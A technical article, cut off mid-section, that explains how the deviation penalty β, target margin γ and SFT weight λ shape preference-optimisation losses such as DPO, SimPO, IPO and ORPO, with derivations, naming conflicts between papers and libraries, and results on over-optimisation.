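# Hyperparameter sensitivity in preference optimisation: the deviation penalty, the target margin and the SFT weight

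## Preference losses and the numbers that must be chosen

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which a person or another model has judged to be better. Training makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one. Many methods do this by minimising a single loss function, a formula that assigns a penalty to the model's behaviour on each example.

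These formulas contain a few numbers that do not come from the data, so someone has to choose them before training. Three that come up often are the deviation penalty (β), the target margin (γ) and the weight (λ) on a supervised fine-tuning term. Such numbers are called hyperparameters, and hyperparameter sensitivity is how much the quality of the finished model depends on them.

### From imitation to comparison

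A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model being trained, $\pi_\theta$, is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Products of hundreds of probabilities are very small, so the formulas use logarithms. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so longer responses tend to have lower log-probabilities.

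After pretraining on bulk text, a model is good at continuing text but not especially good at following instructions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) largely fixes this. Developers collect prompts with good responses and minimise $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which raises the probability of each good response. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model can still give unhelpful, dishonest or unsafe answers after SFT. SFT trains the model only to imitate good responses and gives it no examples of what to avoid.

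A preference pair holds a chosen response $y_w$ (for "winning") and a rejected response $y_l$ (for "losing"). People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one, and a machine can also do the judging. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) built some of the training data for *SimPO* this way. They sampled five responses per prompt from the model they were about to train, scored them with a separate ranking model, and kept the highest scorer as chosen and the lowest as rejected.

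To learn from pairs, a method needs some assumption about how judgements relate to quality. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the probability of a judge preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

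When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If their rewards differ by 1, the response with the higher reward has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 3, about 95%.

The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), takes this literally. Developers first fit a separate reward model to the pairs, then use reinforcement learning to make the policy produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Left alone, the policy would wander off to strange text where the reward model's scores mean nothing. So the recipe charges a price for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model as it stood at the start, usually straight after SFT. The price depends on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

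$$\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of each response's log probability under the policy minus its log probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise.

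RLHF works, but it needs a lot of memory and compute. Wang and colleagues note that the usual algorithm keeps four models in memory at once and has the policy generate new responses at every training step.

### From the penalised reward to the DPO loss

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) removes both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived it from the RLHF objective in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The derivation is short and shows where β comes from.

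**Step 1.** Start with what RLHF maximises, which is reward minus β times the KL divergence:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big]$$

Here β is the exchange rate between reward and deviation.

**Step 2.** This problem has an exact solution. Some rearranging turns the objective into $-\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi_\theta$ and a particular distribution $\pi_r$, plus a term that does not depend on the policy at all. A KL divergence is never negative, so the best possible policy is $\pi_r$ itself:

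$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

The ideal policy is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$. The factor $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. If one response has a reward 1 higher than another, its odds against the other are multiplied by 2.7 when β is 1 and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

**Step 3.** The solution is useless as it stands, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could conceivably write. But the formula also works backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

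$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

**Step 4.** The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt and not on the response, so it is the same in both rewards and cancels.

**Step 5.** What remains contains nothing but log-probabilities that a computer can calculate. Put the policy under training in the place of the ideal policy, and choose its weights so that the observed preferences become as probable as possible. That gives the DPO loss, averaged over the dataset:

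$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\rho(y_w) - \beta\,\rho(y_l)\big), \qquad \rho(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The log-ratio $\rho(y)$ measures how much more probable a response is under the policy than under the reference model. Each term inside the brackets of the loss is an implicit reward, and the difference between them is the reward gap. At the start of training the policy and the reference model are identical, so the gap is zero and the loss is 0.69 for every pair, whatever β is. Suppose that the chosen response's log-ratio later rises by 5 and the rejected one's falls by 5. The gap is then 10 before multiplication by β. With β at 0.1, the scaled gap is 1 and the loss is 0.31. With β at 0.5, the scaled gap is 5 and the loss is below 0.01, so further training can barely reduce the loss on that pair.

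The KL divergence itself has disappeared. Nothing in the DPO loss measures how far the policy has moved over the responses it would actually write, and β survives only as a multiplier on the gap. It still acts as a deviation penalty, though the guarantee behind that name concerns the ideal solution, under the Bradley-Terry assumption, and not whatever a real training run reaches. (β also affects how strongly each pair pulls on the model.)

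### One loss with three numbers

Researchers have proposed many variations on DPO since. Most of them fit one template:

$$\mathcal{L} = f\Big(\beta\,\big[s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big] - \gamma\Big) \;-\; \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

The score $s$ is the quantity the method compares between the two responses, which in DPO is the log-ratio to the reference model. The target margin γ is the amount by which the scaled gap should exceed zero. The last term is ordinary SFT on the chosen response, with weight λ. Setting γ and λ to zero and using $f(z) = -\log\sigma(z)$ gives DPO.

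The function $f$ turns a shortfall into a penalty. DPO's logistic $f$ keeps falling towards zero without reaching it, so widening the gap always lowers the loss. SLiC-HF (Sequence Likelihood Calibration with Human Feedback) uses a hinge, $f(z) = \max(0, -z)$, which is zero once the gap reaches the margin. IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) squares the difference between the gap and its target, so it penalises an overshoot as much as an equal shortfall.

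The table groups seven methods by which of these numbers they contain. The losses are as Meng and colleagues list them. The counts in the last column come from *SimPER* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), except ORPO's, which follows from its loss.

| Method | Score $s$ | Reference model | β | Target margin | SFT term | Loss settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | log-ratio to reference | yes | yes | none | none | 1 |
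| IPO | log-ratio to reference | yes | yes | fixed at 1/2 after scaling by β | none | 1 |
| SimPO | length-normalised log-probability | no | yes | γ | none | 2 |
| SLiC-HF | log-probability | no | fixed at 1 | δ | λ | 2 |
| CPO | log-probability | no | yes | none | λ | 2 |
| ORPO | log-odds | no | fixed at 1 | none | yes, but λ multiplies the preference term | 1 |
| KTO | log-ratio to reference, one response at a time | yes | yes | none | none; two λs weight chosen and rejected responses | 3 |

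SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) divides each response's log-probability by its number of tokens, which removes most of the effect of length on the score. It has no reference model, so its β cannot penalise deviation from one and only scales the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, note that SimPO can still be viewed as having a reference model that assigns every token equal probability. After division by length, such a model would add the same constant to both scores, which would cancel when one is subtracted from the other.

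The division also puts SimPO's β on a different scale. If two responses of 200 tokens have log-probabilities that differ by 40, the difference per token is 0.2. Meng and colleagues tried β between 0.01 and 0.1 for DPO and between 2.0 and 2.5 for SimPO, but we can't tell from these ranges which method trains more cautiously.

In IPO, β sets both the strength of the deviation penalty and the target margin. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) recounts that IPO was motivated by a concern that DPO restrains the policy too weakly and can produce a policy that always gives the same answer. IPO therefore sets a finite target for the gap, which is $1/(2\beta)$ for the raw gap and 1/2 once the gap is multiplied by β. The raw target is 5 when β is 0.1 and 50 when β is 0.01. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) stresses that this target is the same for every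 pair in the dataset, however much the two responses differ in quality.

KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) fits the template worst. It does not need pairs. It compares each response's scaled log-ratio with a baseline, β times the KL divergence, and pushes good responses above the baseline and bad ones below. Its two λs, neither of which is an SFT weight, set how much the good and the bad responses count.

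### The same letter for different numbers

Anyone who copies a value from one paper or code library into another should check what the letter stands for. ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) causes the most confusion. Its loss is the SFT loss plus λ times the preference term, so a larger λ means relatively *less* SFT, the reverse of λ in CPO or SLiC-HF. Dividing the whole loss by λ converts it to their convention, so an ORPO λ of 0.1 amounts to an SFT weight of 10. Two training libraries, Swift and the widely used TRL, also call ORPO's λ "beta". According to Hugging Face's *ORPO Trainer* documentation, the same setting is λ in the ORPO paper and "alpha" in the original code. When Gorbatovski and colleagues added a real β to ORPO, a multiplier on the gap in log-odds, they had to warn in a footnote that some code uses "beta" for the loss weight.

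SimPO's γ has a similar problem. Meng and colleagues put it outside the factor β, as in the template above. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, put it inside, so that β multiplies the margin along with everything else:

$$\beta\,\Delta - \gamma \qquad \text{versus} \qquad \beta\,(\Delta - \gamma'), \qquad \gamma' = \gamma/\beta$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in length-normalised log-probability. The two forms describe the same family of losses, but the numbers differ a lot. For one model Wu and colleagues ran SimPO with β at 10 and a margin of 0.4. In the original convention that margin is 4.0, more than twice the largest value that Meng and colleagues searched. From here on γ means the margin outside the factor, unless the text says otherwise.

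Other cases are less extreme. Some papers call IPO's parameter τ and others call it β. Most write the loss with a target of $1/(2\tau)$, but *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) puts the parameter inside the square and uses a target of 1/2. The two versions differ by a constant factor and have the same minimum. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation uses one "beta" setting for several losses. This setting is the deviation penalty for DPO, τ for IPO, and the reciprocal of the margin for the hinge loss, so raising it lowers the hinge loss's target. TRL also logs "margins", which measure the gap the policy has reached, multiplied by β, rather than the target margin. Swift adds an SFT term with weight 1.0 to SimPO by default, so developers who want SimPO as published have to set that weight to zero.

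### What the loss does not contain

β, γ and λ are loss settings: they change what training aims at. A training run has other settings that concern how it gets there. The learning rate is the size of each adjustment to the model's weights, the batch size is the number of examples behind each adjustment, and the number of epochs is how many times training goes through the dataset. TRL's DPO trainer, for instance, starts from a β of 0.1, a learning rate of one millionth and three epochs, and a developer can change each without touching the others.

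In practice the two groups are hard to separate. Meng and colleagues fixed the batch size at 128 and the number of epochs at one, because those values worked well for every method they tried. But the learning rate had a large effect on the results and its best value differed between methods, so they searched for it separately for each one. An experiment that varies β at a single learning rate may therefore show only which β suits that learning rate.

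"Best" here usually means best on one of three benchmarks, all judged by a strong language model. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, and for each one GPT-4 Turbo compares the trained model's answer with its own. The length-controlled win rate is the share of these comparisons that the trained model wins, after a correction for response length. Arena-Hard has 500 technical problem-solving queries and measures how often GPT-4 Turbo prefers the trained model's answer to an older GPT-4's. MT-Bench has 80 questions in eight categories, and a GPT-4 model grades each answer from 1 to 10 without comparing it with another model's. Meng and colleagues found that MT-Bench barely separates methods, so small differences on it deserve little trust.

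### Nobody knows the values in advance

Preference losses are probably easier to tune than reinforcement learning, which uses extra models and is unstable, but their hyperparameters cannot simply be left at their defaults. Rafailov and colleagues presented DPO as needing no significant hyperparameter tuning, and in the same month Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, called their method easier to tune than RLHF. A year later, Meng and colleagues concluded that tuning is crucial for all of these methods, including DPO, and that earlier papers may have reported weak results for rival methods because they had not tuned them properly. Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned every method under one protocol and found that many of the previously reported advantages over DPO disappeared.

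The settings Meng and colleagues chose for SimPO illustrate the difficulty of choosing these numbers. They trained two Mistral models and two Llama 3 models. For Mistral, they set γ to 1.6 for the model that had gone through SFT only and 0.3 for the one its makers had already tuned to follow instructions. For Llama 3, the order was reversed, with 1.0 for the SFT-only model and 1.4 for the instruction-tuned one. The learning rates ranged from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶. They generally recommend keeping γ between 0.5 and 1.5, but both of their Mistral values fall outside that range.

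No formula predicts these values from the model and the data. Meng and colleagues list the need to tune γ by hand among the limitations of their method. The standard approach is a grid search, which fully trains and evaluates one model for every combination of a few candidate values per setting, then keeps only the one that scores best. The number of runs is the product of the number of candidates for each setting, so it multiplies with each additional setting. A full grid over the β, γ and learning-rate values listed for SimPO takes 48 runs. Xiao and colleagues describe the process as trial and error that requires substantial computation, particularly for large models.

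## What the deviation penalty β does

The DPO loss multiplies the reward gap by β, so changing β has three effects. It changes how far the ideal policy lies from the reference model, how confidently a given gap predicts the judge's choice, and how strongly each preference pair influences the model relative to the other pairs. The distance from the reference model describes the solution that training aims for, while the weighting of pairs matters at every training step.

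### The price of KL divergence

The RLHF objective, in which β weights the KL divergence penalty, can also be written as maximising reward under a fixed limit on the KL divergence. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, treat β as the Lagrange multiplier of that constrained problem, meaning the penalty weight that would produce the same policy without the limit. A tighter limit corresponds to a higher β. But the conversion depends on the rewards, so a developer who would accept a KL divergence of 10 can't work out the matching β before training.

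Suppose that judges prefer the chosen response 80% of the time. The logistic loss is lowest when the scaled gap equals the log-odds of the preference, a standard result that Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, apply to DPO. Odds of 80 to 20 are 4 to 1, so

$$\beta\,\Delta^* = \log\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \log 4 \approx 1.39, \qquad \Delta^* = \frac{\log 4}{\beta}$$

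where $\Delta^*$ is the ideal gap before multiplication by β. It is 13.9 when β is 0.1 and 2.8 when β is 0.5. In terms of odds, the ideal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of writing the chosen response rather than the rejected one by $4^{1/\beta}$. That factor is 16 when β is 0.5 and about a million when β is 0.1.

If a reference model writes only these two responses, each half of the time, the ideal policy writes the chosen one 67% of the time with β at 2, 80% with β at 1, 94% with β at 0.5, and practically always with β at 0.1. Only a β of 1 makes the policy favour the chosen response exactly as often as the judges do. DPO usually uses a β of 0.1 or below, which turns a moderate preference into near certainty.

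The penalty applies to the gap between two responses, not to the probability of either one. A policy can reach a gap of 13.9 by making the chosen response more probable or the rejected one less probable. Wills and colleagues point out that both responses may lose probability even when their ratio moves in the right direction. The lost probability has to go to other responses, which may not appear in the data.

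### The temperature of a preference classifier

A policy trained with DPO is also a classifier that predicts which of two responses a judge will prefer. Lee and colleagues write its prediction as

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(z_\theta - z_{\text{ref}})\big), \qquad z = \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)}$$

with $z$ calculated once for the policy and once for the reference model. The difference between the two is the unscaled reward gap. In this formula β is an inverse temperature. Classifiers often divide their raw score by a temperature before turning it into a probability, and a high temperature pulls every prediction towards 50%. A β of 0.1 is a temperature of 10, and a β of 0.5 is a temperature of 2.

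With an unscaled gap of 5, the classifier gives the chosen response a 62% chance of winning when β is 0.1 and a 92% chance when β is 0.5. To predict 80%, it needs a gap of 13.9 when β is 0.1 and 2.8 when β is 0.5, as in the previous example. A small β keeps the prediction closer to 50% for a given gap, so the policy has to move a long way before the classifier predicts a high probability.

If the policy is flexible enough to reach every ideal gap, the trained classifier predicts 80% whatever β is. Changing β then changes the policy but not the fit to the preferences, so β can't repair a mismatch between the Bradley-Terry model and the judges. Suppose judges prefer response A to B 80% of the time and B to C 80% of the time. The model adds the log-odds and predicts that A beats C 94% of the time. If A beats C only 80% of the time, no choice of rewards fits all three comparisons, however the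 gaps are scaled. Wills and colleagues measure this kind of inconsistency by adding up the preference log-odds around triangles of responses. They prove that it can leave an error that a larger model doesn't remove, even when the judges' preferences contain no cycles.

### The weight of each pair

Training changes the model's weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, which the gradient gives. For one pair with unscaled gap $\Delta$, the gradient of the DPO loss is

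$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\,\beta\;\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\;\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The bracketed term is the direction that makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable. It is multiplied by β, which is the same for every pair, and by a weight $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ between 0 and 1. The weight is 1/2 when the gap Δ is zero. When the gap is wide, the weight is close to 1 if the model orders the pair wrongly and close to 0 if it orders the pair correctly.

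A larger β makes this weight more selective. Take one pair that the model orders wrongly by 0.5 and another that it orders correctly by 0.5. The ratio of their weights is $e^{0.5\beta}$. The values of β below are typical of SimPO, where gaps are differences in length-normalised log-probability and 0.5 is a large one. (SimPO's target margin is left out here.)

| | β = 2 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
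| Weight of the wrongly ordered pair | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Weight of the correctly ordered pair | 0.27 | 0.076 | 0.0067 |
| Ratio of the two weights | 2.7 | 12 | 148 |
| β × weight, wrongly ordered pair | 1.5 | 4.6 | 9.9 |
| β × weight, correctly ordered pair | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.067 |

Both pairs contribute to training when β is 2, but the correctly ordered pair contributes almost nothing when β is 10. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *ξ-DPO* that β acts as a hidden filter on the data as well as a scaling factor. They say that raising β increases the influence of wrongly ordered pairs and reduces the influence of pairs that are already far apart, and that a developer can't adjust one effect without the other. They consider this the reason β is so hard to set. However, raising β doesn't always reduce the influence of a correctly ordered pair. The product of β and the pair's weight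 rises until the scaled gap reaches about 1.3, then falls. For a gap of 0.5, the fall begins at a β of about 2.6.

The same arithmetic applies to DPO on a different scale, since only the product of β and the gap matters. DPO sums log-probabilities over whole responses, so gaps of 10 are common. A pair ordered wrongly by 10 has 2.7 times the weight of one ordered correctly by 10 when β is 0.1, and 148 times the weight when β is 0.5. Every gap in DPO starts at zero, so all pairs start with equal weight, whereas SimPO's initial gaps depend on the initial model, so its β gives pairs different weights from the first step.

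More filtering can help. In *RePO*, Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B with SimPO at β values of 1, 3, 5 and 10. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose with each increase and then levelled off. This result doesn't isolate the effect of β, because they held the margin fixed in their own convention, where β multiplies it, so γ in the original convention also grew tenfold. RePO's own loss is built on the limit as β grows without bound, where the weight is either on or off.

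### When preferences are deterministic

The ideal gap of $\log(4)/\beta$ is finite because the judges sometimes disagree. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) consider the case where they never do in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, the paper that introduced IPO. If every judge prefers the chosen response, its log-odds of winning are infinite, and dividing them by β still gives an infinite gap. The ideal policy then never writes the rejected response, however high β is. In theory, β restrains the policy less as preferences approach certainty, and not at all once they reach it.

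Datasets can produce perfect agreement artificially because they record few judgements per pair. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the example of a true preference of 80% estimated from only a few judgements. Three independent judges would all choose the better response about half of the time ($0.8^3 = 0.51$). When a dataset records a single judgement per pair, the observed preference is always 0% or 100%. The loss depends only on the recorded label, so for an isolated pair its minimum lies at an infinite gap even if the judge nearly chose the other response.

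The logarithm in the log-odds makes the problem worse. Raising a preference from 50% to 60% adds about 0.4 to the log-odds, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.3%. DPO therefore rewards the second, almost meaningless improvement as much as the first.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF partly avoids this problem by accident. Its separate reward model would also need infinite rewards to fit certain preferences perfectly, but developers regularise reward models, so they underfit, their rewards stay finite and the KL penalty still has an effect. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model. IPO restores it by giving the gap a finite target.

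Even with a finite gap, the policy can move far from the reference model. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that IPO, like DPO, controls only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities and does not keep either probability near its value under the reference model. Many different policies satisfy the same ratios. The objection seems right, and it applies to every loss that depends only on the gap.

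### Why β still matters in finite training

β makes a difference because training stops long before any gap becomes infinite. From the determinism argument alone, we would expect β to make no difference on most preference datasets.

A simplified calculation shows how slow the last part of the journey is. Consider one pair, and assume that each step of plain gradient descent changes the unscaled gap in proportion to $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. The number of steps needed to bring the scaled gap $u = \beta\Delta$ from zero to some value is then proportional to

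$$\frac{u + e^{u} - 1}{\beta^2}$$

Going from a scaled gap of zero to 10 takes about 145 times as many steps as going from zero to 5. In practice, a pair's gap grows much more slowly once its scaled value reaches a few units. A scaled gap of 5 is an unscaled gap of 50 when β is 0.1 and 10 when β is 0.5, so β roughly determines the unscaled gap at which the policy nearly stops changing. A long enough run can still push the policy further, so Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as an extra form of regularisation.

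Neural networks add another limit because they use the same weights for every pair, so they can't set each pair's gap separately. If judges disagreed across many similar prompts, the updates from those pairs partly cancel. A model that can't memorise every label then behaves somewhat as if the preferences were uncertain.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β for one epoch each. They found that the final KL divergence depended clearly on β for all three losses. β therefore restrains the policy in runs of ordinary length, although it does not do so at the theoretical minimum.

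### How β interacts with Adam and the learning rate

With plain gradient descent, a larger factor β in front of the gradient makes training faster, because each change to the model's weights is the gradient multiplied by the learning rate. But language models usually train with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the size of each change, so a larger factor doesn't necessarily speed up training.

For every weight in the model, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the recent gradients and a running average $v$ of their squares. Its change to that weight is

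$$-\,\eta\;\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every gradient becomes five times larger, $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ both become five times larger and the ratio stays the same. Wu and colleagues make this point in *RePO*, where they leave the factor β out of a plot of SimPO's gradient because Adam normalises it away. They state it as a property of the optimiser and don't test how much of β's effect it removes in practice.

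In DPO, Adam cancels the effect of β almost exactly at the first step, because all gaps are zero, all weights are 1/2, and the whole gradient is proportional to β. Two runs with β at 0.1 and 0.5 make almost the same first update. They separate later, as the gaps open and the weights $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ begin to differ. Adam can't cancel that difference, because it changes how much each pair counts relative to the others. When all the weights shrink together, Adam does partly compensate, because $\sqrt{v}$ gradually shrinks too. The shrinking weights therefore slow the updates less than the calculation for plain gradient descent suggests.

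In the simplified calculation, plain gradient descent needs 25 times as many steps to reach a given scaled gap at a β of 0.1 as at 0.5. One factor of 5 comes from the β that multiplies the gradient, and the other from the larger unscaled gap that a small β requires. If Adam removes only the β that multiplies the gradient, the ratio falls to 5.

With Adam, then, the learning rate largely determines how fast the gaps open, and β determines when the pull on each pair fades. Each setting can hide the effect of the other. If a low learning rate and a single epoch produce unscaled gaps of only 2, a pair's weight is 0.45 with β at 0.1 and 0.27 with β at 0.5, so the two runs will probably be fairly similar. If a higher learning rate produces gaps of 20, the weights are 0.12 and 0.00005, and the run with the larger β has stopped learning from that pair.

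This reasoning assumes that the preference term is the whole loss. The gradient of an SFT term does not contain β, so if the loss includes one, a larger β also increases the weight of the preference term relative to the SFT term, and Adam can't undo that change.

### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when a policy keeps improving on its training objective while the quality of its answers declines. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this for policies optimised against a separate reward model. They used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges, trained a proxy reward model on its labels, and tracked the gold score as they optimised against the proxy.

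DPO has no proxy reward model to exploit, but Rafailov and colleagues found much the same pattern. They used about 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and three sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each trained model's summaries with those in the dataset. Plotted against the final KL divergence, the win rate rose, peaked and fell. A smaller β gave a larger KL divergence, so lowering β helped up to a point and then did harm. The fitted curve had the form that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning:

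$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}]}$$

with $a$ and $b$ as fitted constants. A quadratic in $d$ fits about equally well, so the exact formula matters less than the hump. Each evaluation used 256 prompts, which gives a win rate near 50% a standard error of about 3 points. The data can support a hump but not fine distinctions between neighbouring values of β.

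Runs with a low β reached their best win rate after a quarter of an epoch, then got worse as the KL divergence kept rising. The best β thus depends on how long training lasts. It also depends on model size: at the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model moved further from its reference model than the larger models did, and began to over-optimise almost at once. IPO generally ended with a lower KL divergence than DPO at the same β, and showed little or no over-optimisation at 6.9 billion parameters.

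A high β also has drawbacks. Rafailov and colleagues tested how well the length of a response alone predicts its log-ratio $\rho(y)$. Length was a better predictor in models with a tighter KL budget and in smaller models. They hypothesise that a policy with little room to move learns the simplest feature that separates good answers from bad ones, which in human preference data is often length.

A developer also can't find the β with the highest win rate by watching the training curves. For DPO and SLiC, the loss and the accuracy with which the policy ranked the two responses in a pair both had little relation to the win rate. Someone has to generate answers and judge them, which is a large part of why searching over β is expensive.

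Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how little the data constrains the policy. Their smallest example has one prompt, three possible responses (A, B and C) and two contradictory judgements, one for A over B and one for B over A. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the policy keeps the probabilities of A and B in the same ratio as the reference model. If the reference model gives them equal probability, the loss is as low for a policy that writes each of them half of the time as for one that writes both equally rarely and almost always writes C, which appears in neither judgement. In a slightly larger artificial task, they trained a small network on a single preference pair with β at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. At all three values, considerable probability moved to sequences outside the data. Raising β can slow this drift but doesn't control where the probability goes.

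All of these language-model runs used RMSProp, which divides each gradient by the size of recent gradients, much as Adam does. The differences between values of β therefore probably come more from the weighting of pairs than from larger or smaller steps. The runs also used a single learning rate, and the position of the hump might well move at another.

### Theory of the best β

If a low β leads to over-optimisation and a high one prevents learning, there should be a best value in between. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, derive one for χPO, their modification of DPO. χPO replaces the log-ratio in the DPO loss with the ratio plus its logarithm:

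$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \quad\text{becomes}\quad \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

χPO adds a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which punishes large departures from the reference model much more heavily than the KL divergence does. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.05, the ideal policy can multiply a response's probability by up to about $e^{20}$ (485 million) under the KL penalty, but only by up to roughly 21 under χPO's.

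Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true reward of a policy, $\hat\pi$ the policy that χPO produces, and $\pi^*$ any policy that a developer would like to match. Leaving out constants, Huang and colleagues prove that with high probability

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2} \;+\; \beta\,C \;+\; \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}$$

Here $\varepsilon^2$ is the error in the rewards that the method infers from the data, which shrinks in proportion to the number of pairs. The coverage coefficient $C$ is the average of $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over responses from $\pi^*$. It is large when the desired policy often writes things that the reference model rarely does. The term $\beta C$ is the cost of excessive caution, and $\varepsilon^2/\beta$ is the cost of over-optimisation. Their sum is smallest at

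$$\beta = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{C}}$$

so four times as much data halves the best β, and so does a coverage coefficient four times as large.

A developer can't use this formula directly, because the coverage coefficient depends on a policy that nobody has yet and the error depends on the true rewards. Huang and colleagues say in a footnote that, for this reason, it is unclear how to choose the best β from data. They offer a fallback that doesn't require knowing $C$, with β proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ pairs. It gives a weaker guarantee, and its constant still contains quantities that are hard to determine for a language model, such as the range of the rewards and the size of the set of possible policies.

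DPO has a worse problem, because sometimes no β is good. Huang and colleagues construct a worst case with a safe response of reward 1/2, which the reference model writes half of the time, and two rare responses with rewards 1 and 0, each with probability $1/(2n)$. With $n$ pairs, there is a fair chance that neither rare response appears in the data, so DPO may confuse the two. If it does, and β is below $1/(2\log n)$, it favours the worthless response over the safe one. With 1,000 pairs the threshold is about 0.07, and at a β of 0.05 DPO writes the worthless response 22 times as often as the safe one. Above the threshold, the main loss comes from staying too close to the reference model. Real datasets may be less difficult.

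Their experiment nevertheless suggests that a low β is risky. They trained the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on the Reddit summaries, with three runs per setting. The table shows win rates against a baseline, as judged by GPT-4o.

| β | Epochs | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
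| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

At the usual setting of β = 0.05 and one epoch, DPO and χPO perform indistinguishably. When β is cut to 0.005, DPO loses 41 points and χPO loses about 6. Extra epochs hurt DPO at both values, which is consistent with a low β and longer training both letting the model move too far from the reference model. χPO still requires a choice of β, but a bad choice in this range hurts it much less than it hurts DPO.

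### Low-gap and high-gap data

The best β also changes with the quality difference within the pairs. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested this in *β-DPO* on about 170,000 dialogues between people and an assistant, published by Anthropic. They treated the original pairs as low-gap data, in which the two responses are close in quality. To make high-gap data, they kept each chosen response and replaced the rejected one with the output of a Pythia model that had gone through SFT only. They trained Pythia models of three sizes for one epoch and measured how often GPT-4 preferred the trained models' responses to the dataset's chosen ones.

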